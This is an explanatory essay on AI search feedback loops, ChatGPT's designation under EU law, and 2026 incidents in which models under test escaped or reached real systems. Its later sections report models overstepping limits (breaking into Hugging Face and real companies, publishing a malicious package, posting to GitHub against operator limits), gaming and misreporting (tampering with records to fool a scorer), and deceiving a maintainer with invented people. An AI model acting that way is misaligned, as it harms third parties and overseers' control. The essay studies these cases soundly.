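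Whether such a mistake dies out depends on r, the average number of new pages each page causes. If r is 0.5, one page leads to half a page, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r), or two pages including the original. If r is 0.9, the total is ten. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit in this simple model, although in practice people would eventually correct the error or lose interest.

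The formula also helps evaluate the LessWrong post's claim that the traces agents leave compound over time. Pages can accumulate without feedback. If a hundred agents receive the same question and each leaves one page regardless of what it finds, there are a hundred pages and r is zero. Compounding requires agents to leave additional pages because they found earlier ones, and the examples don't show that.

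People have always copied one another's mistakes, and ordinary search engines have helped by ranking the copies. AI search can also restate a mistake it finds in fluent new words, which makes the copies harder to recognise. In the lounge example, people still decided to publish, but the shops' software publishes queries automatically, without anyone making that decision. Several parties then share responsibility for the loop, since the model writes the queries, the site publishes them, and a search company chooses what to index.

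A slower feedback loop runs through the people who write the original pages. If fewer readers visit a site, its owner earns less and may publish less, which leaves AI search with less material to search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies that found people asked fewer questions and participated less on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, after ChatGPT launched. A study of Wikipedia found that readership fell more for popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers, but it found weaker evidence that people edited less.

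These studies cover chatbots in general, so they don't isolate the effect of search, and even a model without web access could draw programmers away from Stack Overflow. Agarwal and Sen also raise the possibility that good publishers might block AI systems to protect their business, which would make the answers worse. Restricting a model to cached pages wouldn't prevent the problem, because somebody still has to write new pages to cache.

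### ChatGPT as a search engine under EU law

European law already deals with some of these effects, regardless of whether the AI has left its box. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has special rules for any search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that category on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

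ChatGPT easily met the size test. OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to the end of March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). It was less obvious that ChatGPT met the law's definition of a search engine, which is a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT often answers without searching, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies because it responds to people's prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

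OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including risks to elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental health. An outside auditor must examine the service every year. OpenAI must also share data with regulators and approved researchers, and keep a public archive of advertisements. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The designation doesn't mean OpenAI has done anything wrong, and the Commission can withdraw it if the number of users stays below the threshold for a year.

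The Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification, until January 2027. Hajdari puts the deadline at the end of November, which is only three months after the announcement and appears to be a mistake.

The rules may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the user figures cover only its search function, while most people experience it mainly as a chatbot. They think the chat function could still come under the risk assessment as a "related system", but the Commission hasn't settled this. If it excludes the chat function, a misleading answer about an election could come under the strict rules when ChatGPT had searched the web, but not when the same model had relied on its training.

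The law also names threats to media pluralism as a risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should therefore examine how its choice of sources affects publishers. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right under the same law to request data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. Outside researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for similar data, which could help show how ChatGPT's answers affect their readers.

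Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts the largest technology companies and treats search chatbots partly as competitors of Google. Under a July 2026 decision on the act, chatbots that search the web can qualify for access to Google's search data. This makes it easier for AI companies to build better search tools, though the EU also requires the largest of these companies to study the harm those tools may do.

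## Models that left their test environments, and what counts as escape, 2026

The shop pages and lost clicks came from access that somebody had allowed. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed cases where models under test reached external systems that nobody had meant them to touch. Nearly all the models were taking hacking tests with the usual safety filters switched off, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a search assistant would do the same. They are more useful for working out what counts as an escape.

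### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents could install software packages through an internal service, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On July 8, some agents got past these limits and reached the public internet. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models and data sets. They also obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

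Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also used four accounts on four other services. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on July 20 and published its first public account the next day. OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By August it was calling the behaviour misaligned, though it still considered the circumstances rare.

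The trouble had started in May, during training, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. These notes clearly changed what later agents did, unlike the shop pages that agents' searches had created. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the July events at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

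OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. On June 27, an alert led its staff to the improvised message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, one day before agents reached the internet again.

A smaller episode from May is closer to the old question of whether an AI with a search engine is already acting outside its box. Some of OpenAI's research runs could reach the web through a controlled service the company provided. On May 26, agents using this service found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI had approved the agents' access for reading the web, but the tokens they found also let them write to it.

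OpenAI also reported a case unrelated to hacking tests, in a description quoted by Mowshowitz. A model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got around its sandbox's restrictions and posted them on GitHub. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the model followed the contest's instructions over a clear limit set by its operator.

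### When the connection was open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, supplied the environment for all six. Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machines. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

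Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

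Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The search had missed some runs, however, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to warn it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything.

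An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's environment. It too had been told it had no internet access, and it attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI (2026) attributed the access to a misconfiguration and reported no known effects beyond that site's own data.

The prompts in these tests made a false statement about the environment but didn't give an order. Someone who is told a door is locked and then finds it open hasn't been told to stay inside. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access".

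That would remove one excuse, but an open route out of the test environment doesn't explain everything the models did after they left. A human tester who found they had reached a real company would be expected to ask before breaking in.

### When web access was allowed but its use was not

AISI gave its agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Their task was to break into simulated networks. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover what they could do on the rest of the internet.

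AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

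AISI says this was not an escape, because it had allowed internet access and no agent broke out of the sandbox. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". His wording is also fair, because AISI chose to give the agents open internet access and a hard hacking task without monitoring designed to track the test as it ran.

In a borderline case in August 2026, a model with a web task found its permitted route to the web broken and tried other routes. Training may explain such behavior. OpenAI's review of its own training found that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. In May, for example, an agent with no internet access was given a spreadsheet to complete from files on Google Drive, and it tried to break into the package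 service to get them. Cutting off the web can therefore give a model a reason to look for a way around the restriction if its task still needs the web.

AISI counts a model as having escaped only if it breaks through a barrier. Under the broader definition, a model escapes if it reaches something that was meant to be off limits, so the two definitions classify the cases differently.

| Case | Did the operators want it on the web? | Did it break out of its sandbox? | Did it reach something they meant to keep it from? |
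|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's ordinary web search | Yes | No | No |
| AISI's tests | Yes, to download tools | No | Yes, real people and projects |
| Tests at Irregular | No | No, the connection was open | Yes, real companies |
| OpenAI's July tests | No | Yes | Yes, Hugging Face and others |

Under the broader definition, the cases in the last three rows are all escapes, although only OpenAI's agents had to break out. The definition applies regardless of blame, so a model can escape in this sense through someone else's mistake, without any sign that it knew it had left.

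### Was it the setup, the task or the model?

Anthropic at first blamed the setup for its incidents. It wrote in July that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about OpenAI to CNN, observing that the sandbox was never completely cut off from a network (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). She thought companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly.

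Good evidence supports this reading. Models from two competing companies attacked real namesakes of fictional targets in the same supplier's environment, which is hard to attribute to one company's training. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. But a bad setup explains how a model could reach a third party's server better than it explains why the model broke in.

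Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, blamed the way models pursue their tasks. He told CNN that they consider consequences only if someone trains them to. Someone who had to get $10 million by the end of the day could rob a bank vault, if being arrested afterwards didn't matter.

OpenAI's figures support him. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/0.22 divided by 0.07/0.78). Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

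Anthropic has the best evidence about the cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations, and it misbehaved more than it had before that training. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers in ways it hadn't intended. These findings give some weight to Habryka's 2022 warning about training models with web access, although the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, not in a training run as Willison had inferred.

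"Hyperfocused" doesn't describe everything the agents did, though. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. A model pursuing only its own score wouldn't take that risk. The researchers also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said the agents did it to get the solutions.

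Most worryingly, the models may have known the limits and ignored them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly took part. The AI policy publication Transformer called the incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, told CNN there was now real evidence that misaligned systems "will essentially commit crimes" without strong safeguards.

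Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it kept writing that it was in a simulation. Early on, it noted that uploading its package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's written reasoning during the run had clearly done so about 1% of the time.

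Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. This evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay within the task worked 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if three steps earlier.

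These results show a model that went ahead unless it was certain it was attacking real people, and that quickly gave its own recent actions more weight than a rule. They don't show that it knew the people were real and didn't care. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should have avoided such strong claims in July about what Claude believed. Anthropic's method is also limited, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

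The setup therefore explains most of how the models at Irregular got online, but very little of what Opus 4.7 did after recognising a real company. Even that model seems to have assumed it had permission, since it attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that it didn't. The strongest evidence of knowing disobedience concerns OpenAI's agents in July. It comes from three people who spent a total of six days at the company, but they had more than a thousand full transcripts.

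Outsiders had pressed for that access. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had called for disclosure. Schulman asked how the agent had "rationalize[d] its behavior". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a long list of questions and soon became one of the three investigators. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

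### The pauses in training

On July 25, OpenAI shut down the internal model that had led the attack and stopped all training related to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model, until that work could move to more secure systems.

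Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had found early evidence that Astra's hacking ability might reach "Critical", the highest level on its risk scale. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. By September, OpenAI's personal agents were running on GPT-6 Astra, so the pause delayed the work without changing its direction.

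OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Under its new research rules, high-risk work can use only a cached internet service, while other research may fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case. AISI has also stopped granting internet access by default in its hacking tests, and staff must now justify each decision to grant it.

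Anthropic's response was less consistent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with its hacking tests of unreleased models.

Leading AI companies backed a public letter about "pacing" the development of advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate this between companies and countries. Cappos had told CNN that one company's pause may not last because security slows a company down, so each has a strong incentive to do without it unless its competitors have it too.

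### What the law would count

Most of the relevant rules concern harm or control and hardly mention the web. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control of a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so it wouldn't qualify on that ground.

Another part of SB 53 might apply, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had tampered, on a small scale, with records of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer. ExploitGym tests hacking and wasn't designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether a scorer counts as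 "monitoring" and whether the tampering shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is broader. It defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if no one has been hurt yet. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing, but it had not been directing them for more than a week. The code has a separate provision for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, and the attack on Hugging Face fits that category much better.

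In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exception would exclude the attack itself, as well as the incidents at Irregular and AISI. An exception for tests makes sense if nothing that happens in a test can hurt anyone else, which was no longer true by July.

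The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. This rule would suit the cases at Irregular, because a company whose database Claude had entered wouldn't need to prove what Claude believed or whose mistake had left the connection open.

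None of these definitions would cover an ordinary search query, because it injures nobody, the operator can stop it, and it does what the operator intended. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest, because a permitted request can have an effect that nobody intended. If a model followed a badly built link and cancelled a stranger's ticket, the stranger might have a claim, even though the model had never left its sandbox. If a search caused an online shop to create an empty page, the shop would have a much weaker claim, since it would struggle to show any damage.
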